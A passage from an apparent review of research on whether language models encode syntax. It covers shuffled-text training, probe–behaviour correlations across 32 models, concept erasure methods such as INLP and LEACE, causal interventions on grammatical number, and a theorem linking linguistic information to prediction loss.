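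### Training on shuffled sentences

English depends heavily on word order, so syntax trees should be hard to recover from a model trained only on scrambled sentences. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order. For some versions, they kept short runs of two, three or four words together. For another, they drew words at random according to their frequency, so the text contained no real sentences.

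The models' loss on ordinary Wikipedia text rose steadily as their training text became more disordered. The table compares two probes with two tests of the models' own predictions. The probes had to find each word's head in the Penn Treebank. In the prediction tests, the model had to give the correct form of a word a higher probability than an incorrect one. All figures are percentages, and guessing would score 50 in the last two columns.

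| Training text | Heads found, linear probe | Heads found, larger probe | Verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences | Constructed minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Shuffled, runs of four words kept | 66.5 | 85.6 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Shuffled, pairs of words kept | 64.7 | 84.7 | 61.3 | 74.0 |
| Shuffled word by word | 57.2 | 79.4 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Random words | 57.3 | 80.1 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

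With the linear probe, the model trained on runs of four words scored the same as the normal model, but it was 24 points less accurate on verb agreement. The larger probe found 80% of heads even with the model that was never trained on a sentence. That probe was trained on almost 40,000 sentences in normal order, so it could learn a good deal of English word order by itself if the vectors identified the words and their positions.

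(These scores also cast more doubt on the UUAS of 0.093 that Vigneaux and colleagues found for a RoBERTa trained on shuffled text. The probes differ, but a score that low is hard to square with a linear probe that finds 57% of heads.)

The models were then trained further on normal text for particular tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The one first trained on fully shuffled sentences was on average only 3.3 points less accurate than the normal one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked models succeed on such tasks mostly because they learn which words occur together, not because they rediscover the NLP pipeline. They acknowledge, though, that the tasks may be too easy to require syntax. The prediction tests suggest that this is true of the probes at least, because shuffling seriously damaged the models' grammar and the probes mostly failed to detect it.

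Abdou and colleagues argued in a reply, *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (2022), that the shuffled models had kept some information about normal word order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces, so the pieces of a long word stayed in order. Abdou and colleagues also found language tasks on which shuffled models did clearly worse, even after further training. If they are right, a good probe score from a shuffled model is less surprising, but it is no better a guide to how well the model handles grammar.

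### Comparing 32 released models

All these experiments damage or restrict a model on purpose. Agarwal and colleagues instead tested 32 models as released, from a 14-million-parameter ELECTRA to 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Twenty-one were decoders, seven were encoders, and four were versions of T5, which combines the two. Losses are hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens, so they measured each model's accuracy on the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP, which test prediction only where grammar decides the answer.

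*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* trained three syntactic probes on each model. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and the second was a variant that rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks each axis. The third, the head-word probe, picks the head of each word, so it has to get the direction of the link right.

They also trained a control probe, because a model with generally better vectors might do well on both probes and BLiMP without any direct connection between the two. The control probe takes two words with the same part of speech and estimates how far apart their GloVe vectors are. GloVe vectors ignore context, so this task should not require any knowledge of the sentence's structure. (It differs from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, whose labels are random.)

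For each probe, the researchers fitted a straight line to predict a model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score on the grammatical sentences. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line explains. The version used here includes a correction that can make it slightly negative.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
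| Structural, rotated variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

None of the syntactic probes significantly predicts BLiMP accuracy. The only significant result in the table is for a control probe, which explains little of the variation in accuracy.

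Results for individual phenomena are no more encouraging. After correction for multiple tests, the structural probe and its variant predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement, as in "The cats licked themselves" against "The cats licked itself". On subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect a link, the slope was slightly negative and far from significant. The control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms (p = 0.009), which Agarwal and colleagues take as a reason to distrust the syntactic probes' one positive result.

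To test whether the probe does better on sentences that a given model gets right, the researchers compared each model's UUAS for correct and incorrect pairs in each of the 67 sets. Only eight sets had a significantly higher score for correct pairs in five or more models, and in 41 sets the score was not higher in any model.

The match rates of 40% to 60% reported earlier come from a narrower test that covers only one critical link per sentence. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", that link joins "prints" to "aggravate", because "prints" determines the form of the verb.

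A match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. If a probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model prefers the right sentence in 50% of pairs, the match rate must lie between 40% and 60%, however closely the two are related. Comparing UUAS scores gives better evidence because it avoids this problem.

### What the missing correlation can show

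A study of 32 models could easily miss a real relationship. The structural probe's R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, but with 32 models a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.35, a study of this size would miss it about half the time. The published slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope from about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, 10 more points of UUAS would correspond to 3 more points on BLiMP, which would be a useful relationship. Many of the models also come from the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated models would.

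The mix of encoders and decoders also affects the probe scores. Two models could represent syntax equally well, but one might do so in a form that the structural probe can recover more easily. Nikoulina and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing versions of the same network.

A threshold would also hide the relationship. If a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic structure and all 32 models have it, differences in their probe scores may not affect BLiMP accuracy. CoVe's flat range and RoBERTa's early peak both fit this explanation.

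Chen and colleagues give the most direct evidence that a missing correlation does not rule out a causal role. Across random seeds, they found no correlation between a model's syntactic attention and its capabilities, but when they suppressed syntactic attention during training, BLiMP accuracy fell. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on their models. They remark that their results were mostly negative, so they had no correlation whose cause they could look for. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an intervention could still have been worthwhile.

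Agarwal and colleagues show that comparing two models' UUAS scores is not a reliable way to tell which one handles English grammar better, whether the problem lies in the probe, the models or the small sample.

### When a probe judges grammar better than the model's probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues call behavioural tests such as BLiMP the gold standard for a model's syntactic knowledge. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that, which is that a model's probability for a sentence depends on much besides grammar. People are more likely to write "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which contains a common mistake, than many grammatical sentences with strange meanings. The model's internal vectors might distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more clearly than its probabilities do.

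To test this, Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the vector of the last token. They checked a sample with another language model, which classified about 94% of the damaged sentences as unacceptable. They did not use BLiMP to train the probe. The table shows the percentage of BLiMP pairs in which each method gave the grammatical sentence the higher score. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

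| Model | Model's probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 86–87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 | 88 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 77–78 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 84–85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79 | 84 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 79–80 | 80–81 |

The probe was more accurate than sentence probability for all six models. The gap was larger when the sentences did not come in matched pairs. In CoLA, a collection of single sentences that linguists have judged for acceptability, a random acceptable sentence had a higher probability than a random unacceptable one 62% to 70% of the time, and a higher probe score 74% to 82% of the time.

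The probe also seems to detect more than unlikely text. On pairs where both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", it did worse than the model's probabilities. Its scores on BLiMP correlated only weakly with those probabilities (0.23 to 0.31). Although trained on English, it beat the probabilities on most tests in six other languages. In Swedish, for example, the probe for Gemma 2 9B ranked a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, the probabilities were more accurate in all four models tested.

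The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on labelled examples, and the model's probabilities reflect meaning and word frequency as well as grammar. The probe's advantage also varies by phenomenon. It was more accurate on words such as "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation, but the probabilities were more accurate in every model on anaphor agreement and on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply. So the probe's results are not simply the model's judgements with the effects of meaning and word frequency removed.

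Wang and colleagues report figures that bear on whether better predictors hold more structure, although they were not testing this. The table lists the six models from lowest to highest accuracy by probability, which is almost exactly the reverse of their order by probe accuracy. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the differences by probability are small. Still, OLMo 3 has the highest accuracy on BLiMP when measured by its probabilities and the lowest when measured by the probe.

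## Does the model use the structure that probes find?

Wang and colleagues could judge grammar better with their probe than with the models' own probabilities, which suggests that a model can hold grammatical information that its predictions do not fully reflect. To find out whether a model uses what a probe recovers, researchers have to intervene on the model's vectors. They can remove a property and see whether the predictions get worse, or change it, for example from plural to singular, and see whether the predictions change accordingly. Relatively few studies of syntax have run either test.

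### Why information can sit unused

Each layer of a transformer adds to a token's vector and passes the rest on, so information can stay in the vector after the model has stopped using it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found an example in BERT-base. They hid the verb in Wikipedia sentences and checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to the form that agrees with the subject. At every layer, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject noun was singular or plural. But erasing the number from the noun's vector made BERT less accurate only in the first eight layers. After that, the number was also encoded at the hidden verb's position, and BERT no longer used the noun's copy. A probe on the noun at layer 10 would therefore score very well on information that doesn't affect BERT's choice of verb.

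Whole structures can go unused in the same way. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read hierarchical variables from small transformers that did not need them for their task. The same happened in a pilot study with a two-layer model trained on subject–verb agreement. That model instead needed a single attention link from the subject to the verb. In three of four training runs, cutting the link in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing. In the fourth, the researchers had to cut it in both layers.

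### Erasing a property one direction at a time

The best-known way to remove a property is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed mainly to remove gender bias from word vectors. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector its component in the direction that the classifier uses.
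3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and stop if it does no better than always guessing the most common label.

If *w* is the direction that the classifier uses, the second step is

```
x_new  =  x − ( (w · x) / (w · w) ) w
```

Here are four invented nouns with two-dimensional vectors. The classifier with the widest gap between singular and plural has *w* = (1, 1). It adds the two coordinates and labels a noun plural if the sum is positive.

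| Noun | Number | Original vector | w · x | Vector after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | plural | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, −1) |
| doors | plural | (1, 3) | 4 | (−1, 1) |
| cabinet | singular | (−1, −3) | −4 | (1, −1) |
| piano | singular | (−3, −1) | −4 | (−1, 1) |

For "keys", *w* · *x* is 4 and *w* · *w* is 2, so the procedure subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). "Cabinet" moves to the same point, so no classifier can tell the two apart by number. The difference between "keys" and "doors" remains, whatever it represents.

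One round is enough here, but in real models many directions each carry part of the information. Each round removes one dimension for a property with two values and up to 41 for a property with 41 values.

INLP also removes only what a linear classifier can find. When Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues erased gender from GloVe vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The later layers of a transformer are not linear either, so they may be able to recover an erased property. (*Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes a variant that erases what neural probes find.)

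### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT-base needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the final layer's vectors and measured how often BERT still chose the right word. In the unmasked version, BERT could see the word and only had to reproduce it. In the masked version, which resembles its training, BERT had to infer a hidden word from the context.

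Any damage to the vectors might lower accuracy, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. The intact model's accuracy was 94% on visible words and 57% to 58% on hidden ones. The table gives all figures in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy, visible words | Visible words: random / property removed | Hidden words: random / property removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 12.3 / 7.1 | 4.7 / 4.7 |
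| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 56.5 / 12.3 | 24.7 / 6.0 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 89.7 / 61.9 | 54.6 / 33.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 92.6 / 83.1 | 56.9 / 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 93.8 / 94.2 | 57.5 / 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 93.9 / 94.3 | 57.3 / 56.2 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities are important for word prediction. Phrase boundaries are not, at least in the last layer, although a probe finds them more easily than dependency labels. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (about 0.09) with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, but six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

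The evidence is strongest for the 12 broad parts of speech and for named entities, where random removal did little harm. It is weak for dependency labels. INLP needed 738 directions to erase them from the vectors of visible words and 820 from those of hidden words. The vectors have only 768 dimensions, and the second count is higher because some of the directions overlap. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that this removed all the information from the vectors of hidden words, so random removal unsurprisingly did just as much harm there.

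As a second control, they added the correct labels back to each vector as extra numbers, then retrained the output layer. If the erasure had removed only the property, accuracy should recover. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on hidden words rose from 33.3% to 66.5%, above the intact model's 57.0%. But the labels reveal a hidden word's part of speech, which the intact model was never given, so accuracy could recover even if the erasure had also destroyed other information. With dependency labels, accuracy reached only 20.5%.

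Removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy most on function words. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on hidden conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but by only 9 points on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the removal and 3,982 after.

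These errors have two possible explanations. BERT may use the category "determiner" to work out that "the" comes next, or it may reach that prediction another way. Erasing the category would damage the prediction even in the second case, because a final-layer vector that strongly favours "the" also indicates that the word is a determiner.

Erasing the property earlier in the network helps separate these explanations. When words were hidden, removing part-of-speech information harmed BERT's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. The effect at layer 3 is hard to explain by the final choice of word. Removing phrase boundaries did the most harm between layers 5 and 7, so BERT may use them there and no longer need them at the end.

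In some cases, later layers rebuilt what INLP had removed. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information about visible words from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. So if removing a property has little effect on the model's predictions, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Removing too much and too little

INLP can also remove information about a property other than the one it targets. Suppose that the first coordinate of a vector encodes grammatical number and the second encodes whether a noun is animate. The training data contain only plural animate nouns, at (1, 1), and singular inanimate nouns, at (−1, −1). The first coordinate alone would separate the groups perfectly, but a classifier trained to maximize the gap between them uses *w* = (1, 1), because the groups are further apart along the diagonal.

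Projection then moves both groups to (0, 0), which removes animacy along with number. But for a plural inanimate noun at (1, −1), *w* · *x* is 0, so projection does not move it and its number is still encoded.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier can go wrong in this way even when the property's own features suffice for perfect accuracy. A correlated feature that also separates the examples closest to the boundary is enough to cause the error. They also prove that repeated projection keeps shrinking the vectors and can eventually destroy all the information in them. In their experiments, removing a property sometimes lowered the accuracy of classifiers that had not used it. They say amnesic probing has this flaw because it treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model used the property.

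Removing random directions does not solve the problem, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with animacy. The control will look harmless even if erasing "number" does damage only because it also removes animacy. The same doubt applies to dependency labels, which correlate strongly with parts of speech. For example, a word labeled with the determiner relation is almost always a determiner.

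### LEACE and the second round of amnesic probing

Newer erasers do much less damage. Belrose and colleagues introduced one in *LEACE* (2023). It is based on their proof that erasure is complete, meaning no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average vector. In the example with four nouns, the plurals average (2, 2) and the singulars (−2, −2) before projection, and both average (0, 0) afterward.

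Many transformations can equalise the averages, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

```
x_new  =  x − W⁺ P W (x − average of all x)
```

Read from right to left, the formula first centres the vector, then *W* rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original vector removes that part.

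LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. When the words were visible, LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11, which Elazar and colleagues also found most important for visible words. INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6, perhaps because it does wider damage.

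Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the amnesic experiments with INLP and with two better erasers, Mean Projection and LEACE. Mean Projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removes the direction between each class's average and the average of the other classes. The intact model predicted 57.0% of hidden words correctly. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after removing the property and after removing the same number of random directions.

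| Property | INLP: property / random | Mean Projection: property / random | LEACE: property / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 17.0 / 9.2 | 44.6 / 56.7 | 48.2 / 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 13.9 / 4.7 | 34.2 / 56.7 | 37.6 / 56.6 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 33.3 / 54.3 | 48.6 / 56.9 | 50.4 / 56.7 |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the original method does not support the original conclusion about them. Mean Projection and LEACE do support it, because they removed only 12 to 45 directions, and removing that many at random did almost nothing, while targeted removal lowered accuracy by 7 to 23 points. The effects are also much smaller than with INLP. Removing dependency labels lowers BERT's accuracy by about 9 to 12 points, compared with 40 or more using INLP.

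Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the tests on named entities or phrase boundaries because the original data were unavailable. They expected no clear effect from either. That is doubtful for named entities, since Elazar and colleagues had found a clear effect. The evidence on both properties still comes only from INLP.

Better erasers still affect features correlated with the one they target. The theorem requires LEACE to give every class the same average on every feature. If plural nouns are more often animate than singular ones, erasing number has to remove that difference too. So the new results show that BERT relies on dependency labels or on something correlated with them.

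Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of much larger causal models. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | Intact | Random removal | LEACE | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
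| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

They conclude that these models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. The comparison with random removal supports this, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Without parts of speech, three of the four Pythia models that they tested predict worse than a predictor that ignores context entirely. A model that had merely lost one kind of information could still fall back on token frequency, so in those three the erasure must have disrupted other processing as well. The choice of eraser also matters, since an older method raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24. (Nikoulina and colleagues also ran removal experiments, in connection with their theorem.)

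### Changing singular to plural

Changing a property gives a more specific test than removing it. If an intervention only damages the model, accuracy in predicting "is" or "are" should fall to chance, about 50%. If it changes the model's representation of the subject from singular to plural, the model should predict the wrong verb almost every time.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this on BERT-base. They used INLP to find eight directions that separate singular from plural subjects, then moved each vector along them:

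```
h_new  =  h − α · (the part of h that lies in the number directions)
```

Setting *α* = 1 erases number, as before, and setting *α* = 2 reflects the vector to the opposite side. In the four-noun example, "keys" at (3, 1) has a number component of (2, 2), and subtracting it twice gives (−1, −3), the vector for "cabinet". Hao and Linzen got their largest effects with *α* = 5, which moves the vector well past its mirror image.

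The test sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". BERT originally chose the right verb 91.7% of the time. Changing grammatical number at every position in layer 8 made it choose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. The results were similar in 25 other versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

BERT stores the subject's number in different places depending on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and changing only that word's vector in layers 0 to 6 made nearly every verb choice wrong. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" is also singular, and changing both words' vectors had no effect because BERT had spread the information to other positions as well.

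In layers 10 to 12, changing number had no effect until Hao and Linzen learned the directions from the position of the verb instead of the subject. Accuracy then fell to 7.6% at layer 12. This fits the finding by Lasri and colleagues that information about number moves from the noun to the verb, and that BERT encodes it differently in the two places. Erasing the noun's number directions from the hidden verb did no harm, nor did erasing the verb's directions from the noun. A single probe can recover number from nouns and verbs together, but erasing what that probe found had little effect at the verb.

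Most of the information also reaches the hidden verb indirectly, through other words. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 points when they stopped every word from attending to it.

The directions that encode grammatical number seem to encode little else. When Hao and Linzen changed them in words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. Changing eight random directions instead made its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, about 53 times higher on average. This is better evidence against accidental damage to other information than amnesic probing offers. However, the test sentences came from templates, and every choice was between "is" and "are".

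### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Number is a simple feature of a word, and encoding it is not enough for a model to identify which noun is the subject. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing sentence structure. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" comes after the relative clause "the officers love", so it has to agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, it should tend to predict a verb that agrees with "officers" instead.

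The researchers used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences used only past-tense verbs, which usually don't show number in English, so the directions were unlikely to encode agreement itself. They then hid the main verb and altered its vector to look like that of a word inside the clause, or more clearly like that of a word outside it.

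BERT-base responded as English grammar predicts, but only in the middle layers. Making the verb look as if it were inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong form from about 8% by up to 14 percentage points. Making it look more clearly outside lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but the probability was already low. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, it fell by up to 16 points.

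The intervention made no significant difference where both nouns had the same number or where there was no relative clause, which suggests that the effect comes from the clause boundary. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. This suggests that BERT has a category of relative clause that is partly shared across types.

Probes could read the boundary from every layer, but changing it had the predicted effect only in the middle ones. The effect was also far weaker than Hao and Linzen's reversal of number. After the intervention, BERT still gave most of the probability to the correct verb on average, so either it had other information about which noun was the subject, or the eight directions captured only part of what it encoded about the clause.

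### Comparing ways to find the right direction

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of finding a direction that controls a model's grammar. They used 29 tasks and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Each test uses a pair of sentence openings, such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The researchers take the first opening's vector and replace only its component along the chosen direction with the second's:

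```
new vector  =  b + (s · a − b · a) a
```

Here *b* and *s* are the vectors from the two openings, and *a* is the direction, with length 1. With the invented vectors above, giving "cabinet" the number of "doors" produces (3, 1), the vector for "keys".

The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds shift towards the second opening's verb. Suppose the model first gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1, so the odds are 8 to 1 for "is". If the intervention changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, the odds are 3 to 1 for "are". The odds have shifted by a factor of 24, so the score is ln 24, or about 3.18.

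These are the average scores for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The adjusted score accounts for how well each method can make the model produce arbitrary outputs, an idea that Arora and colleagues adapted from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

| How the method finds the direction | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
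| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Clustering into two groups, no labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variation, no labels | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The linear probe's direction shifts the odds by a factor of about 30, while a random direction has almost no effect. So a direction that a probe learns from labels alone can also affect what the model predicts. (The score uses the most effective word position in each layer, so it does not mean that every direction a probe finds has such an effect.)

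DAS does far better on the unadjusted score because it searches directly for the direction that changes the output most. But it can teach the model arbitrary pairings of input and output. After the adjustment, the linear probe beats DAS in every Pythia model with at least 160 million parameters.

### Agreement in larger models and other languages

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced the circuit, or set of components, that carries the subject's number through Gemma 2B. They found much the same circuit for English and Spanish. Its main component is an attention head that writes the subject's number into the vector at the last position, where a small set of neurons in the final layers reads it. They also used English sentences to find the direction that represents number. When they changed the model's vectors along that direction while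 it processed Spanish, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural. They found signs of similar behaviour in other Gemma models.

This is stronger evidence for a grammatical category than an English result alone, because a direction that merely favoured particular English words should not control Spanish verbs, which have different endings. Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), report shared representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares agreement circuits in 29 languages, including four that do not mark agreement in the verb forms tested. It covers only sentences where the model chose the right form, so it does not explain why models choose the wrong one.

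*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the reflection method to larger models, applying it to agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Some prompts have ungrammatical word order, such as "There key near the boxes", to check that the model follows the right noun instead of a word's usual position.

However, two different circuit diagrams can describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using nouns of different frequencies and three samples for each condition. On average, the circuits kept about 90% to 94% of the full model's accuracy. Circuits for common and rare nouns had different connections, but so did circuits from two samples of equally common nouns. Many of the differences therefore come from the extraction method and the choice of sentences.

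These tests can use sparse autoencoder features in place of whole directions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature in the first layer of the small model Pythia-70m that marks plural nouns for animate things, a narrower category than the linguists' "plural". The researchers removed the feature where it was active and added it to subjects where it was not, and concluded that it is partly responsible for plural verb forms.

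### Can an intervention create the structure it finds?

The success of DAS at arbitrary pairings points to a general problem. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues argued that sufficiently flexible interventions can find almost any structure in a network. One possible reason is that causal transformers almost always give different texts different vectors, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved. An intervention with no limits on its complexity could therefore recover the text from a vector, work out what any chosen theory of grammar predicts for an altered text, and write in a vector that produces the predicted output. The grammar would then be in the intervention, which is the same concern as a powerful probe learning the task itself.

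One reply is to keep the intervention simple. Arora and colleagues limited all seven methods to a single direction, which is too simple to parse a sentence. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because DAS learned arbitrary pairings even with one direction.

A better safeguard is to choose the direction without looking at the outputs it should produce. Hao and Linzen trained their classifiers only to tell singular subjects from plural ones, so the training did not reward changing the verb. The same is true of the relative-clause directions, which came from sentences whose verbs did not show number agreement. When such directions alter agreement as grammar predicts, the search method cannot fully explain the result.

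Methods that train on outputs need their own controls. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) keeps the test sentences but replaces the target words with arbitrary tokens. If an intervention acts on a real grammatical mechanism, it should work on new sentences with the true targets but not with the arbitrary ones.

An intervention meant to alter the subject's number might change the verb in the wrong way, by exciting a neuron that directly favours "are". *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a benchmark for such cases, with agreement as one of its tasks and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers add artificial pathways to a model, including one that drives a single neuron with a strong effect on the answer. They then repeat each successful intervention with the added pathways switched off.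 If the model's decision flips, the intervention had worked through an added pathway rather than the model's own mechanism for agreement.

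## Can it be proved that good word prediction requires linguistic information?

Interventions show what a particular trained model relies on. A model trained differently might predict words just as well without the same information. Experiments on existing models cannot rule that out, but a mathematical proof could. Nikoulina and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's predictions must get worse if its vectors contain no information about some linguistic annotation.

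### The theorem

Let *W* be a sentence, *W_i* one of its words and *x_i* the vector from which the model predicts that word. *T* is an annotation of the whole sentence, such as its sequence of part-of-speech tags. The theorem assumes that *W* fully determines *T*. The vector *x̃_i* contains no information about *T*, so *I*[*T*; *x̃_i*] = 0.

The result depends on two fractions of the sentence's entropy *H*[*W*], which is the average number of bits needed to specify the sentence:

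```
ρ  =  I[T; W] / H[W]        the share of the sentence's information that the annotation carries

σ  =  I[W_i; x_i] / H[W]    the information that the vector gives about word i,
                            as a share of the information in the whole sentence
```

According to the theorem, if *ρ* is greater than 1 − *σ*, replacing *x_i* with *x̃_i* raises the language-modelling loss by at least about (*ρ* + *σ* − 1) · *H*[*W*]. This minimum is higher when the annotation carries more of the sentence's information.

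### The proof, line by line

```
1.  H[T, x̃_i]  =  H[T] + H[x̃_i]

2.  H[T, x̃_i]  ≤  H[W]

3.  H[x̃_i]  ≤  H[W] − H[T]  =  (1 − ρ) · H[W]

4.  I[W_i; x̃_i]  ≤  H[x̃_i]  ≤  (1 − ρ) · H[W]

5.  I[W_i; x_i] − I[W_i; x̃_i]  ≥  σ · H[W] − (1 − ρ) · H[W]  =  (ρ + σ − 1) · H[W]
```

Line 1 holds because the annotation and the new vector share no information, so specifying both takes as much information as specifying each separately. Line 2 holds because both are computed from the sentence and so cannot contain more information than it does. Line 3 combines the first two lines and uses the assumption that the sentence determines the annotation, which makes *I*[*T*; *W*] equal to *H*[*T*]. Line 4 holds because a vector cannot give more information about a word than the vector contains in total. Line 5 subtracts this limit from the information that the original vector gave about the word.

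The information that a vector gives about a word is *H*[*W_i*] − *H*[*W_i* | *x_i*], and the second term is the lowest loss that any output layer could achieve with that vector. Losing information therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by the same amount. A real model's loss rises by approximately that amount, and only if the output layer makes good use of each vector.

The argument does not depend on how the model was trained or built. If the conditions held for English, the conclusion would apply to every model that predicts words from such vectors, including future ones.

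### How large ρ would have to be

The condition that *ρ* exceed 1 − *σ* is very hard to meet. Nikoulina and colleagues assume that *σ* is well above zero but do not estimate it. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, and each word takes 10 bits to specify by itself but 6 bits given the words before it. The sentence's entropy is then about 20 × 6 = 120 bits. A vector can give at most 10 bits about one word, even if it identifies the word completely, so *σ* is at most 10/120, or about 0.08. The theorem therefore requires *ρ* to be above about 0.92.

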